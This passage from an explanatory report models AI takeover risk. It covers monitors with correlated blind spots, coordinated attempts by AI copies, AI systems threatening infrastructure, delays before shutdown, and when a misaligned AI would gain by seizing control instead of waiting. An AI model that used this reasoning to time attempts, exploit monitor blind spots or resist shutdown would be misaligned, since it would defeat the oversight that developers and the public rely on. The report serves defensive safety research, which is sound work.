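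Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one such item. By a standard measure, the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

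Better models may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs.

Failures are also correlated in software that AI writes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and many of their versions failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI coding agents wrote the programs in three programming languages. At least two of the 48 accepted versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions had the same geometrical error. They used the circle through three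 points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Correlated monitors are usually better than one monitor, but by less than you would expect from multiplying their error rates.

None of these experiments measures the chance of a blind spot for takeover attempts. The models were judging ordinary claims or writing ordinary programs, and nobody was trying to fool them. An AI trying to evade its monitors would probably concentrate on weaknesses they share, which would make the average figures too optimistic. The averages also don't show how misses are distributed across actions. A joint miss rate of 2.3 percent could mean that every harmful action has a 2.3 percent chance of getting through on each attempt, or that one kind of action in 43 always gets through, in which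 case d is zero for an AI that finds such an action and keeps using it.

### What silence reveals

A run of silent failures leaves W unchanged in the basic model, but when the odds depend on a hidden fact, the run is evidence about those odds. In the blind-spot example, the chance that ten attempts all end silently is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, if there is a blind spot, and 0.69^10, or about 2.4 percent, if there isn't. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 10 and 90 percent gives 0.090 and 0.022. The chance of a blind spot after ten silent attempts is therefore 0.090/(0.090 + 0.022), or about 80 percent. The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other numbers of attempts.

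| Silent attempts so far | Chance of a blind spot | AI's chance of eventually winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 81% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |

An AI could do this calculation, since it knows how many attempts it has made. Each failed attempt that goes undetected would give it more reason to keep trying.

In the security-flaw example, the same silence is reassuring. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being decisive if the flaw exists and a 10 percent chance otherwise, so silence is evidence against the flaw. Ten silent attempts lower the probability of the flaw from 10 to about 3.3 percent, and the AI's chance of eventually winning from 5 to about 1.7 percent. How to interpret ten silent attempts therefore depends on whether the main uncertainty is about detection or about success.

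The people guarding the AI are in a worse position because they don't know that there have been ten attempts. In the first example, the chance of a blind spot is about 14 percent after one undetected attempt and 99 percent after twenty. If the AI has made no attempts, the lack of detections is not evidence about blind spots.

Suppose, again for illustration, that there is an even chance that the AI never attempts a takeover, and that otherwise it makes ten attempts in the first year and continues until something decisive happens. As before, there is a 10 percent chance that the monitors have a blind spot. Before the year begins, the overall risk of takeover is half of 12.9 percent, or about 6.5 percent. After a year in which nothing visible happens, the chance that the AI is trying has fallen from 50 percent to about 10 percent. But if it is trying, the monitors probably have a blind spot,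 so its chance of eventually succeeding is 81 percent. The overall risk has therefore risen to about 8.2 percent.

The risk would fall with different numbers. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty* treats survival as some, but not strong, evidence of safety, because an advanced AI might behave well until it is ready to turn on people.

Comparing monitors with one another can't rule out an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an error common to every AI judge on a panel survives averaging, and that the judges' scores alone can't reveal it without an outside reference or further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They present the models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both, they have made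 the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are both right.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a system for processing a satellite catalogue that was checked without an outside reference. Its two supposedly independent checks used the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. The errors were found on a second pass through the data, made only because the results "felt thin". One of the checks that exposed them was reading the catalogue's own documentation.

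For AI monitoring, mock attempts can serve as the outside reference if the testers have thought of the AI's method. In the blind-spot example, if the monitors catch even one mock attempt that uses that method, there is no blind spot. If they miss ten out of ten, the chance of a blind spot rises to about 80 percent.

Correlated mock attempts can reveal less than their number suggests. Bay and Yearick apply a formula from survey statistics, by which n attempts with correlation ρ are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average. This can't exceed 1/ρ, however large n is. If attempts in the same test environment have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence about other environments as ten independent attempts. It would be better to try many different environments a few times each.

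### Attempts at the same time

Shutting an AI down after catching it helps only if the shutdown happens before another attempt succeeds. If many copies of an AI act together, one can succeed even if people catch others. Clymer and colleagues call this strategy "blitzkrieg". They imagine AI systems launching simultaneous cyberattacks to get their weights off the developer's servers, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds.

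When shutdown comes too late to matter, d drops out of the calculation, which leaves the naive formula. With illustrative values of 1 percent for s and 9 percent for d, a hundred simultaneous and independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent for an unlimited series of attempts made one after another. People would catch nine of the hundred attempts on average, and the chance of catching none is less than one in ten thousand, but catching some would not stop the others.

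If the copies act in smaller batches, the AI's chance of winning falls in between. Suppose people shut everything down after any batch in which they catch an attempt, unless another attempt in that batch has already succeeded. With independent attempts and the same s and d, the AI eventually wins about 15 percent of the time with batches of ten and about 40 percent with batches of fifty.

All this assumes that the attempts are independent, which may be least plausible when copies of one AI attack the same defences at the same time. If every copy relies on the same exploit, and the exploit works either everywhere or nowhere, then a hundred attempts have the same 1 percent chance of success as one. With total correlation, an AI that made its attempts in sequence would also get the same result every time, so its W would be 1 percent, not 10.

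Bay and Yearick prove that correlation of this kind can only lower the chance of at least one success. Their proof again uses Jensen's inequality, which applies because the chance that all attempts fail, (1 − s)^n, is convex in s. The chance of success also cannot exceed the probability that success is possible at all. In the security-flaw example, an exploitable flaw exists only 10 percent of the time, so a hundred simultaneous attempts have a 10 percent chance of success, and adding more attempts would not raise it.

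If s varies more smoothly, extra attempts keep adding to the risk, but slowly. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems of varying difficulty, it shrinks only as a power law, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains. Under the earlier Dirichlet distribution, where s averages 1 percent, a hundred simultaneous attempts have about a 22 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand have about 37 percent. Although this distribution left W unchanged for sequential attempts, it makes a large difference for simultaneous ones.

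Outcomes of repeated runs of a real AI system can be strongly correlated. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial auditing tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of single runs. If the outcomes had been independent, at least one of eight runs would have passed on 99.99 percent of tasks, and all eight on about 5 percent. The actual figures were 87 and 44 percent. The model passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated runs raised the chance of at least one pass much less than the naive formula predicts. These figures can't be applied to takeover attempts, which are a very different kind of task, but there is no obvious reason to expect copies of one model to behave less alike in them.

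A simultaneous attack requires many copies to take part, and Clymer and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. The copies might all have been pretending to share their developers' aims while waiting for a good opportunity. A jailbreak, meaning an input that makes an AI ignore its restrictions, could spread from one system to the next like a computer virus. So could an idea that leads AI systems to stop obeying people. The spread would be most dangerous if affected systems kept behaving normally for a while, because people would then have no early cases to catch.

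The copies would also have to know when to begin. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers monitor communication between AI systems and estimate how likely many illicit messages are to go unnoticed. Monitoring would give people a chance to catch the plan before the first attempt. It would be less useful if the copies could coordinate without messages, for instance by all acting on the same date or in response to the same public event.

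They also suggest making sure that AI systems have different vulnerabilities, so that a single jailbreak can't affect them all. This should reduce the number of systems that join an attack, but it could also make the attackers' attempts less alike. For a given s and number of attackers, less similar attempts are more likely to include at least one success. If s is 1 percent, twenty independent attackers have about an 18 percent chance of at least one success, while a hundred that all succeed or fail together have a 1 percent chance. Variety among AI systems therefore clearly helps only if it keeps the number of attackers very small or makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

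## Learning, delay and incomplete shutdown

The basic model assumes that every attempt has the same odds and that the series ends the first time the AI is caught. But an AI may learn from its failures, developers may respond to a catch by improving their defences and carrying on, and a shutdown may come late. Each requires only a small change to the formula. The figures in the worked examples are again illustrative unless a source is named.

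### Odds that change from one attempt to the next

Let s_i and d_i be the chances of success and detection on attempt i. The AI reaches that attempt only if all the earlier ones failed silently. The chance of this, r_i, is the product of (1 − s_j − d_j) over every earlier attempt j, with r_1 equal to 1. Adding up the AI's chances of winning on each attempt gives

W = Σ s_i × r_i.

With constant odds, this is the geometric series that sums to s/(s + d).

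The odds can change if an AI learns from its silent failures, as Clymer and colleagues warn it might. Suppose d stays at 10 percent, while s starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point with each silent failure. Without learning, W would be 1/11, or about 9 percent. With learning, W is about 35 percent. The table shows where the extra risk comes from.

| Attempt | Success probability (s_i) | Chance of reaching it (r_i) | Chance of winning on it |
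|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 78% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 15% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 20% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The AI is more likely to win on its sixth attempt than on any other, because s is still low before then and the series has usually ended by later attempts. The average series lasts only about 6.5 attempts, so the AI doesn't need a long run of failures to benefit from what it learns.

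The AI could also learn to avoid detection. If s stays at 1 percent, and d starts at 10 percent but falls by a tenth of its current value after each undetected failure, W is about 40 percent.

How well Clymer and colleagues' practice attempts correct for this learning depends on how many there are. In the first example, where the true W is 35 percent, testers who allow no practice would measure an s of 1 percent and estimate W at 9 percent. After nine practice failures, they would measure an s of 10 percent and, if they used that figure for every attempt, estimate W at 50 percent. The same method would give an estimate of 33 percent after four practice failures and 37.5 percent after five.

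Five is therefore the smallest cautious number here, but testers couldn't know that without knowing how fast the AI learns. They could find out by measuring s after zero failures, one failure, two failures and so on, then using the whole sequence in the sum. They would also have to remeasure d each time, or they would miss any learning that helps the AI avoid detection.

Defenders can improve too, but equal gains in percentage points don't cancel out. If s stays at 1 percent while d starts at 10 percent and rises by one point per attempt, W falls only from 9 to 6.5 percent. If both rise by one point per attempt, W increases to about 25 percent, because one extra point doubles an s of 1 percent but raises a d of 10 percent by only a tenth.

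Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar contest for society as a whole. Their "capability–control gap" is the difference between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a gap which stays the same may already be unsafe. In the last example, for instance, detection stays nine points ahead of success throughout, yet each new attempt is more dangerous than the one before, because W depends on the ratio of s to d, not their difference.

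Real odds are unlikely to move in even steps of one point. EleutherAI thinks it is very hard to work out through verbal argument how the race between oversight and evasion will go, and its essay aims to model quantitatively how the two develop together.

Developers can also raise d deliberately for part of a deployment. Redwood Research considers an AI that makes more than 1,000 attempts and can't tell whether it is early or late in its deployment. If people carefully oversee the first 0.25 percent of its work, there is a 92 percent chance that they oversee at least one attempt, though they might still fail to recognise it. This precaution does little against an AI that makes few attempts, since with ten attempts the chance is about 2.5 percent.

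### When the AI stays in service

Under the "one and done" policy, the AI makes no more attempts after the first catch. At the other extreme, developers put the AI straight back to work after each catch. In *Catching AIs red-handed*, Redwood Research imagines safeguards that catch 99 percent of a scheming AI's attempts, while the other 1 percent succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, an AI that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If each catch halves the next attempt's chance of success, that chance falls to about 2 percent.

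A higher starting risk raises the total risk. Suppose s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at 2 percent and people catch every attempt that fails. Over 50 attempts, the AI has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once if s stays constant, and about a 4 percent chance if each detection halves s. With halving, the chances for successive attempts are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 percent and so on, and their sum never exceeds 4 percent, however many attempts there are.

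The response has to be fast enough to keep that sum small, because the chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the chances on the individual attempts. If each catch cuts s by only a tenth, the chances add up to 20 percent and the total risk is about 18 percent. If the sum grows without limit, an AI that can go on forever will almost surely succeed, even if its chances shrink every time. For example, s could be 2 percent on the first attempt, half of that on the second, a third of it on the third, and so on. The total risk is about 9 percent after 50 attempts and 25 percent after a million, and it keeps rising.

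In practice it would be more worrying if s stopped falling. Suppose each catch halves s from 2 percent until it reaches 0.1 percent, where it stays because the developers can't fix the remaining weakness. The total risk is about 8 percent after 50 attempts, which looks like a success for the policy, but it is 64 percent after a thousand.

These examples leave out silent failures, from which developers learn nothing. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* treats the more general case by dividing a deployment into rounds, each of which ends when people catch an attempt or one succeeds. The chance of staying safe is the product of the chances of catching the AI before it succeeds in each round, where each chance depends on how many earlier attempts developers have to learn from. With an s of 1 percent and a d of 9 percent, the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning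 in the first round. If each catch halves s and leaves d unchanged, its chance is 5.3 percent in the second round and 2.7 percent in the third, and its total chance over all rounds is about 19 percent.

So carrying on roughly doubles the risk in this example. That is at the low end of Redwood Research's guess for real deployments, which is that continuing to use an AI after catching it would add one to five times the risk the developer had already run before the first catch. When the risks are small and each catch multiplies the next round's risk by a factor f, the later rounds together add f/(1 − f) times the risk of the first. The guess therefore implies an f between one half and five sixths, so each catch cuts the next round's risk by at least a sixth. This seems achievable if developers understand what they have caught, but it depends on how much they would learn, which nobody has measured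 for takeover attempts.

A catch also changes what developers believe about their AI, and this can have the opposite effect. In an example from Redwood Research, developers start with a 25 percent chance that their model is scheming and a 10 percent chance that it will escape at some point if it is scheming, so the overall risk of escape is 2.5 percent. Then they catch it, and the chance of scheming rises to 100 percent. They find that several defences would each have stopped the attempt, and they strengthen those defences further. They now put the overall risk of escape at 2 percent, a fifth lower than before the catch.

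The overall risk fell only because the chance of escape, given scheming, dropped to a fifth of its earlier value. Anything less than a fourfold drop would have raised the overall risk. Redwood Research calls the story optimistic and says the investigation might instead reveal that the attempt came far too close to succeeding, in which case the developers could confidently decide to shut the model down. If they kept it running with the chance of escape still at 10 percent, the overall risk would have quadrupled.

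Developers can study only the attempts they catch, so their fixes may lower s for attempts of that kind and leave the others as dangerous as before. Redwood Research warns against relying too heavily on the caught examples, some of which might not be serious attempts, and advises developers to keep testing their defences against the best attempts that testers can devise.

### Shutdown after several catches

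Developers might withdraw an AI only after they have caught it several times, perhaps because any single incident could be an accident. Suppose that shutdown takes k catches, and that s and d stay the same until then. Silent failures still have no effect on who wins. Of the attempts that don't fail silently, a share d/(s + d) are catches and the rest are successes. People win only if the first k of them are all catches, so the AI's chance of winning is

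1 − [d/(s + d)]^k.

With k = 1, this is the basic formula. If s is 1 percent and d is 9 percent, the AI wins 10 percent of the time when one catch is enough to shut it down and 27 percent of the time when it takes three. To bring the figure back down to 10 percent with three catches, people would need to roughly triple d, to about 28 percent.

Buck's shortcut for this case is to divide d by k and put the result into the basic formula. The table compares the two methods when s is 1 percent.

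| Catches before shutdown (k) | d = 9%, exact | d = 9%, shortcut | d = 30%, exact | d = 30%, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 28% | 25% |
| 30 | 96% | 77% | 63% | 50% |

The shortcut understates the AI's chances whenever k is more than 1. With a d of 30 percent and 30 catches, it gives 50 percent when the true figure is 63 percent. The error is small when the AI is unlikely to win, and it never exceeds about 20 percentage points, so the shortcut is good enough for a rough estimate.

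It is exactly right for a different policy, in which each catch has a 1 in k chance of leading to shutdown. Both policies allow k catches on average, but under this one shutdown sometimes follows the first catch, which is better for people than always waiting for the kth.

That second policy is a reasonable model of incomplete shutdown. Let c be the chance that catching the AI ends its attempts. Otherwise, suppose it carries on as before, for example because someone overruled the decision to shut it down or a copy stayed in service. Then W = s/(s + cd). If s is 1 percent and d is 9 percent, W rises from 10 percent when c is 1 to about 18 percent when c is one half, and to 53 percent when c is one tenth.

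The formula for k catches also applies to developers who plan to train the misbehaviour away. Redwood Research suspects that somewhere between 10 and 1,000 caught escape attempts would provide enough data to mostly resolve the risk of further ones. To collect ten catches with at most a 5 percent chance that an attempt succeeds first, d has to be about 200 times s, and for a thousand catches it has to be about 20,000 times s. Developers who need a thousand examples would almost certainly have to make the AI's attempts less likely to succeed long before they had enough data for the training.

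### The time between detection and shutdown

Even if developers shut the AI down after one catch, they need time to do it. Suppose that L further attempts fit between the detection and the shutdown, and that each still succeeds with probability s. Catching these attempts makes no difference, because the shutdown is already on its way. The AI wins either before the first catch or during the delay, so its overall chance is

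W + (1 − W)[1 − (1 − s)^L].

For an s of 1 percent, a d of 9 percent and an L of 50, this comes to 10 percent plus 90 percent of 39.5 percent, or about 46 percent. Twelve further attempts are enough to double the original 10 percent, and a hundred raise it to 67 percent. (If shutdown takes three catches and is also 50 attempts late after the third, the AI wins 56 percent of the time.)

Better detection can't make up for a delay of this size. If people caught every attempt that didn't succeed, d would be 99 percent and W would be 1 percent, but with 50 attempts still to come the AI would win 40 percent of the time. Halving the delay to 25 attempts, with no change in detection, reduces the original 46 percent to 30 percent.

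The formula assumes that L is known. If L varies, using its average overstates the risk. For example, if there is an even chance of no further attempts or a hundred, the AI wins about 39 percent of the time, but using the average of 50 gives 46 percent. A more serious problem is that both L and s may change after a catch. People on the alert may stop attempts that would otherwise have worked, which lowers s. But Redwood Research notes that an AI that learns it has been caught might behave much more brazenly and attack more often, which raises L.

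L is the rate of attempts multiplied by the time people take to respond. A developer that runs ten times as many copies may therefore face ten times as many further attempts, even if its staff respond just as quickly.

After detecting an attempt, people have to understand what they have seen, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that control depends on whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. An alarm that leads to the right decision a week too late counts as a detection in the basic model, but it may not prevent anything.

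Developers can take a long time to understand an incident because a false accusation has serious consequences. Redwood Research counts an incident as a catch only if developers are extremely confident that the AI meant to do harm, and expects that reaching that confidence will probably take a huge investigation after a series of smaller ones. It suggests that the developer could shut down temporarily during the investigation.

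A pause of this kind can greatly reduce the AI's chance of winning. Suppose that the AI makes ten attempts a day, and that after the first alarm people take two days to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to withdraw the AI. The AI then gets 50 further attempts and has the 46 percent chance of winning given above. If people instead suspend the AI within half a day and investigate while it is offline, it gets five further attempts and wins about 14 percent of the time. However, they must be willing to suspend it for alarms that turn out to be false.

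Redwood Research expects many stakeholders to strongly oppose shutting a model down, and notes that customers are likely to want contracts that penalise the developer if the model becomes unavailable. It therefore wants developers to commit themselves in advance and to write exceptions for escape attempts into those contracts. It also thinks a responsible developer could conclude that running a model it knows to be scheming is worth the danger if the model's work greatly reduces the risk from other developers' AIs.

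The same post sets out a minimum policy for a reasonable company. When the company first finds evidence that a model in use is scheming, it should disclose this publicly and halt virtually all use of that model and any other that is at least as capable. It should resume only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety believes that resuming is the company's best way to reduce risk. In the probabilistic models, the halt keeps L small, and the outside review makes it less likely that the AI returns to use with its odds unchanged. Buck, who wrote the post, guesses that companies which deploy known schemers won't be that responsible.

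Shutting down AI systems can also be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues describe a "strike", in which AI systems built into hospitals, electric grids or food supply chains privately threaten to bring down those services unless the developers help the AIs escape. Even if the developers detect the attempt, understand it and decide correctly, they risk a catastrophe whether they refuse or give in.

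## Models in which the AI chooses whether and when to act

In the basic model, the AI makes one attempt after another, and s and d are fixed. But an AI that wants power can choose when and how to make an attempt, or whether to make one at all, and each choice changes the odds. Similarly, a bookkeeper who waits to steal until the auditor is on holiday is much less likely to be caught than one who steals on a random day, even though the firm's controls are the same.

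Suppose s is always 1 percent. On most days people catch 30 percent of attempts, but one day in twenty the monitoring lapses and they catch only 1 percent. An AI that picks its days at random eventually wins about 3.4 percent of the time. If it can recognise the lapses and acts only then, it wins 50 percent of the time. Testers who measured d on random days would get the average right and W badly wrong. (The worked figures are again illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

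An AI that can hold off on attempting a takeover may never attempt one. Its choice depends on what it would gain from success and lose from failure, so models of this choice come from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals should choose under uncertainty.

### The confrontation model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that can either keep working under human control or permanently seize control, which the paper calls confrontation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is as capable as people at most tasks.) The AI earns a reward r for each time step in which it works. While people are in control, they shut it down with probability p in each step. If the AI confronts them, it loses a one-time amount C and earns nothing in that step, but it then earns r in every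 later step with no risk of shutdown.

The model also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience. It is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward received immediately. An AI with a γ of 0.99 values a reward at the next step 99% as much as the same reward now.

An AI that never confronts anyone is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. Adding up its discounted rewards gives

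r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it confronts people immediately, it gets −C + γr/(1 − γ). Setting r to 1, so that C is measured in steps' worth of reward, confrontation pays only if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and p is 1 percent. Confrontation is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 before costs, and cooperation is worth 1/0.0199 = 50.25, so the difference, C*, is 48.75. The AI would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step. A less patient AI, with a γ of 0.9, would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth, even if its risk of shutdown were 10 percent per step. With a γ of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, the AI would not confront people even at zero cost, because it would lose the current step's reward and cares too little about later ones.

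Saklakov then adds people who know the AI's incentives. If the AI loses nothing by confronting them, their best move is to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to cooperate. Peace is stable only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off.

The paper concludes that misaligned AIs will almost always have an incentive to seize control, which is a stronger claim than its formula supports. The conclusion relies on a theorem that, for most possible goals, the best strategy avoids shutdown, but an AI's reason to avoid shutdown can be too weak to justify confrontation. In four of the six cases that Saklakov tabulates for misaligned AIs, confrontation isn't worthwhile for the AI.

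### When the attempt can fail

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, carries no penalty itself, and leads to shutdown if it fails. In the main example, acting is then worth s × 99, which exceeds the 50.25 from continuing to work only if s is above about 51 percent. An AI with a 30 percent chance of taking over would therefore do better to keep working.

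The even odds result from the chosen numbers. When γ is close to 1, the lowest acceptable s is approximately (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + p), which is one half if the AI's discount rate, 1 − γ, equals the shutdown rate, p.

| Discount factor (γ) | Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Lowest s at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.3% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9.1% |

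An AI in little danger of shutdown has a lot to lose, so it should attempt a takeover only when success is nearly certain. If it expects to last only about ten more steps, it should accept a one-in-ten chance of success. A more patient AI should also accept lower odds, because it puts more value on the endless future that a takeover would secure.

Silent failures also make acting more attractive, since the AI can try again. If attempts take very little time compared with a step, the AI should compare W, rather than s, with the 51 percent threshold. With an s of 1 percent and a d of 9 percent, W is 10 percent, so this AI would never start. It would start only if each attempt were slightly more likely to succeed than to be detected. Detection can therefore prevent attempts as well as end them, and good monitoring might detect no attempts because it has deterred the AI from making any.

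How much an AI has to lose depends on its goals. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith breaks the decision to seek power into the AI's chance of success, how much it values success, how much it dislikes failure, how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is. He writes that the classic arguments for AI risk skip most of these factors because they assume an AI so powerful that takeover is easy and almost certain to work. The factors matter for a weaker AI. For example, one that wants only to make a single paperclip would gain very little from a takeover, and even a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip would make takeover less appealing.

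An AI with more ambitious goals might attempt a takeover at almost any odds. In the "Adequate future empowerment" section of *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines an AI that values every paperclip equally. It expects to make about a dozen under human control but 10^70 if it escapes and takes part in a takeover, so even a minuscule chance of success is enough. The lowest s an AI would accept could therefore be almost anything, and nobody can work it out without knowing what the AI wants.

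### How long to wait

In Saklakov's model, the AI should confront people immediately or never, because its position doesn't improve with time. The paper notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable as it waited. Many researchers worry about that case, in which an AI behaves well while it grows stronger.

Suppose that an AI makes a single attempt, cares only about winning, and has a chance s(t) of succeeding if it acts at time t. Waiting has a cost even if the AI does nothing wrong, because people may retrain, replace or withdraw it for other reasons. Call the chance of this per unit of time the removal rate, h. The AI is still in service at time t with probability e^(−ht), so its overall chance of winning is

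e^(−ht) × s(t).

Waiting a little longer raises s by a proportion s′(t)/s(t) per unit of time, where s′(t) is the speed at which s is growing. It lowers the chance of still being in service by a proportion h. The AI should therefore wait as long as

s′(t)/s(t) > h,

and act when the two sides become equal. If its chance of success is growing from 10 to 10.8 percent over the next month, that is proportional growth of 8 percent, so it should wait if the removal rate is 5 percent a month and act if the rate is 10 percent.

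For example, let s(t) be 1 − e^(−0.1t), with t in months. The AI has no chance of success at first, a 63 percent chance after ten months, and is almost certain to succeed after several years. The proportional growth rate of s(t) is 0.1/(e^(0.1t) − 1), which starts very high and keeps falling. Setting this rate equal to h gives the best time to act, 10 × ln(1 + 0.1/h) months.

| Removal rate per month | Month in which the AI acts | Chance of success then | AI wins | AI tries and fails | People remove it first |
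|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 91% | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| 5% | 11 | 67% | 38% | 19% | 42% |
| 10% | 7 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 33% | 15% | 30% | 56% |

(Rows may not add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding.)

Raising the removal rate from 5 to 20 percent moves the attempt from month 11 to month 4 and cuts the AI's overall chance of taking over from 38 to 15 percent. It also makes a failed attempt more likely. People who replace their AIs more often should therefore expect more of the warning shots that Carlsmith describes, and an increase would mean that the policy was working.

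The AI in the table knows how often people remove AIs. If the removal rate rises to 20 percent but the AI still believes it is 5 percent, it waits until month 11, by which time people have probably removed it. Its overall chance of winning is then about 7 percent, half of what it would be if it knew the true rate. An AI that overrates its chances may instead act too soon.

An AI that can fail silently doesn't have to choose between acting and waiting. Let V be its chance of eventually winning if it holds off for now. If it makes a quick attempt and fails silently, it still has V, so its chance of winning is s + (1 − s − d)V. This is greater than V only if

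s/(s + d) > V.

The left side is the formula for W from the basic model, applied to the attempt on offer. At a removal rate of 5 percent, V is 38 percent at the start. The AI should therefore turn down an attempt with an s of 1 percent and a d of 9 percent, which would succeed in 10 percent of decisive cases. But it should accept the quiet attempt described earlier, which would succeed in half of decisive cases, so it might make many such attempts while it waits.

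Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, study a similar choice, that of when a hacker should exploit a software flaw that the victim may fix before or after it is used. They define Persistence as the chance that the flaw will still be usable next period if the hacker leaves it alone, and Stealth as the chance that it will still be usable if the hacker exploits it. If the stakes vary at random from 1 to 6 and Stealth is half of Persistence, the hacker does best to strike immediately, whatever the stakes, when Persistence is 10 percent, but to wait until the stakes are at least 4 when it is 100 percent.

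Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, so its Persistence was probably low. It also avoided detection for 17 months. The model implies that the attackers should have used it as soon as possible, and they apparently did.

For an AI, Persistence corresponds to the chance of not being removed in a given period. The comparison also suggests that h covers more than the risk of removal, since developers can end the AI's opportunity without removing it by fixing the weakness it planned to exploit. But the risk of such a fix may be small. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two web browsers within three years.

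### Whether weak AIs would bide their time

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the risk of waiting could be high enough to force early takeover attempts. Training keeps changing an AI and may change its goals as a side effect. People wouldn't much care if one meaningless goal replaced another, but the change would be a catastrophe by the standards of the old goal. Developers may also apply new alignment techniques or abandon the model for a better one. An AI that understood this might try to seize power before it was ready.

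If so, the first AI to attempt a takeover could be weaker than people expect. According to the post, it might still be below human level at many tasks and have many of the flaws of today's language models. Defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might then work against it.

The argument fails if the AI can protect its goals. "Gradient hacking" means manipulating one's own training to control what it changes. An AI that could do this would keep its goals while training made it more capable, so it would have little reason to hurry. According to the post, the argument depends on whether AIs become capable of gradient hacking before or after they become capable of a viable takeover.

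An AI might also accept some change to its goals. The post describes it weighing the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve, which is the same comparison as in the waiting rule. Suppose people retrain the AI at a rate of 20 percent a month, but each new version continues the plan and would deliver three quarters of what the previous version wanted. Each retraining then reduces what the AI can hope to gain by a quarter, so it should act as if the removal rate were 5 percent a month and wait until month 11 instead of month 4.

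One commenter on the post thinks AIs are very unlikely to have fixed goals, so they would have little reason to rebel early to keep their goals from changing. But the commenter also expects such AIs to be less single-minded, which would weaken their reasons for taking over later too.

On the opposing view, misaligned AIs that could fail in a visible and frightening way would mostly delay acting. The argument is that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to alarm anybody from one too strong to fail, and an AI in that range would probably realise this and wait until it was stronger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains a similar argument about an AI that wants to tamper with its own reward signal. People would shut it down if they found out, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over.

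The range may not be that narrow, since many people can do frightening damage and none can take over the world. The waiting rule shows why the range's width matters. Suppose an AI's chance of success will rise from 5 to 90 percent, and its removal rate is 20 percent a month. If the rise takes three months, the AI has a 55 percent chance of still being in service at the end, so waiting gives it a 49 percent chance of winning. If the rise takes two years, waiting for all of it gives less than a 1 percent chance, so the AI would do better to act now.

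The source of the improvement also matters. A trained model can gain access, information and perhaps extra copies while it waits, but larger improvements in ability usually come from further training or a new model, either of which may replace its goals. In *Adequate future empowerment*, Carlsmith imagines three generations of a model, only the third of which will be able to escape. The first has a reason to play along and wait only if it can pass its goals on to the third, or if the third will have similar goals anyway.

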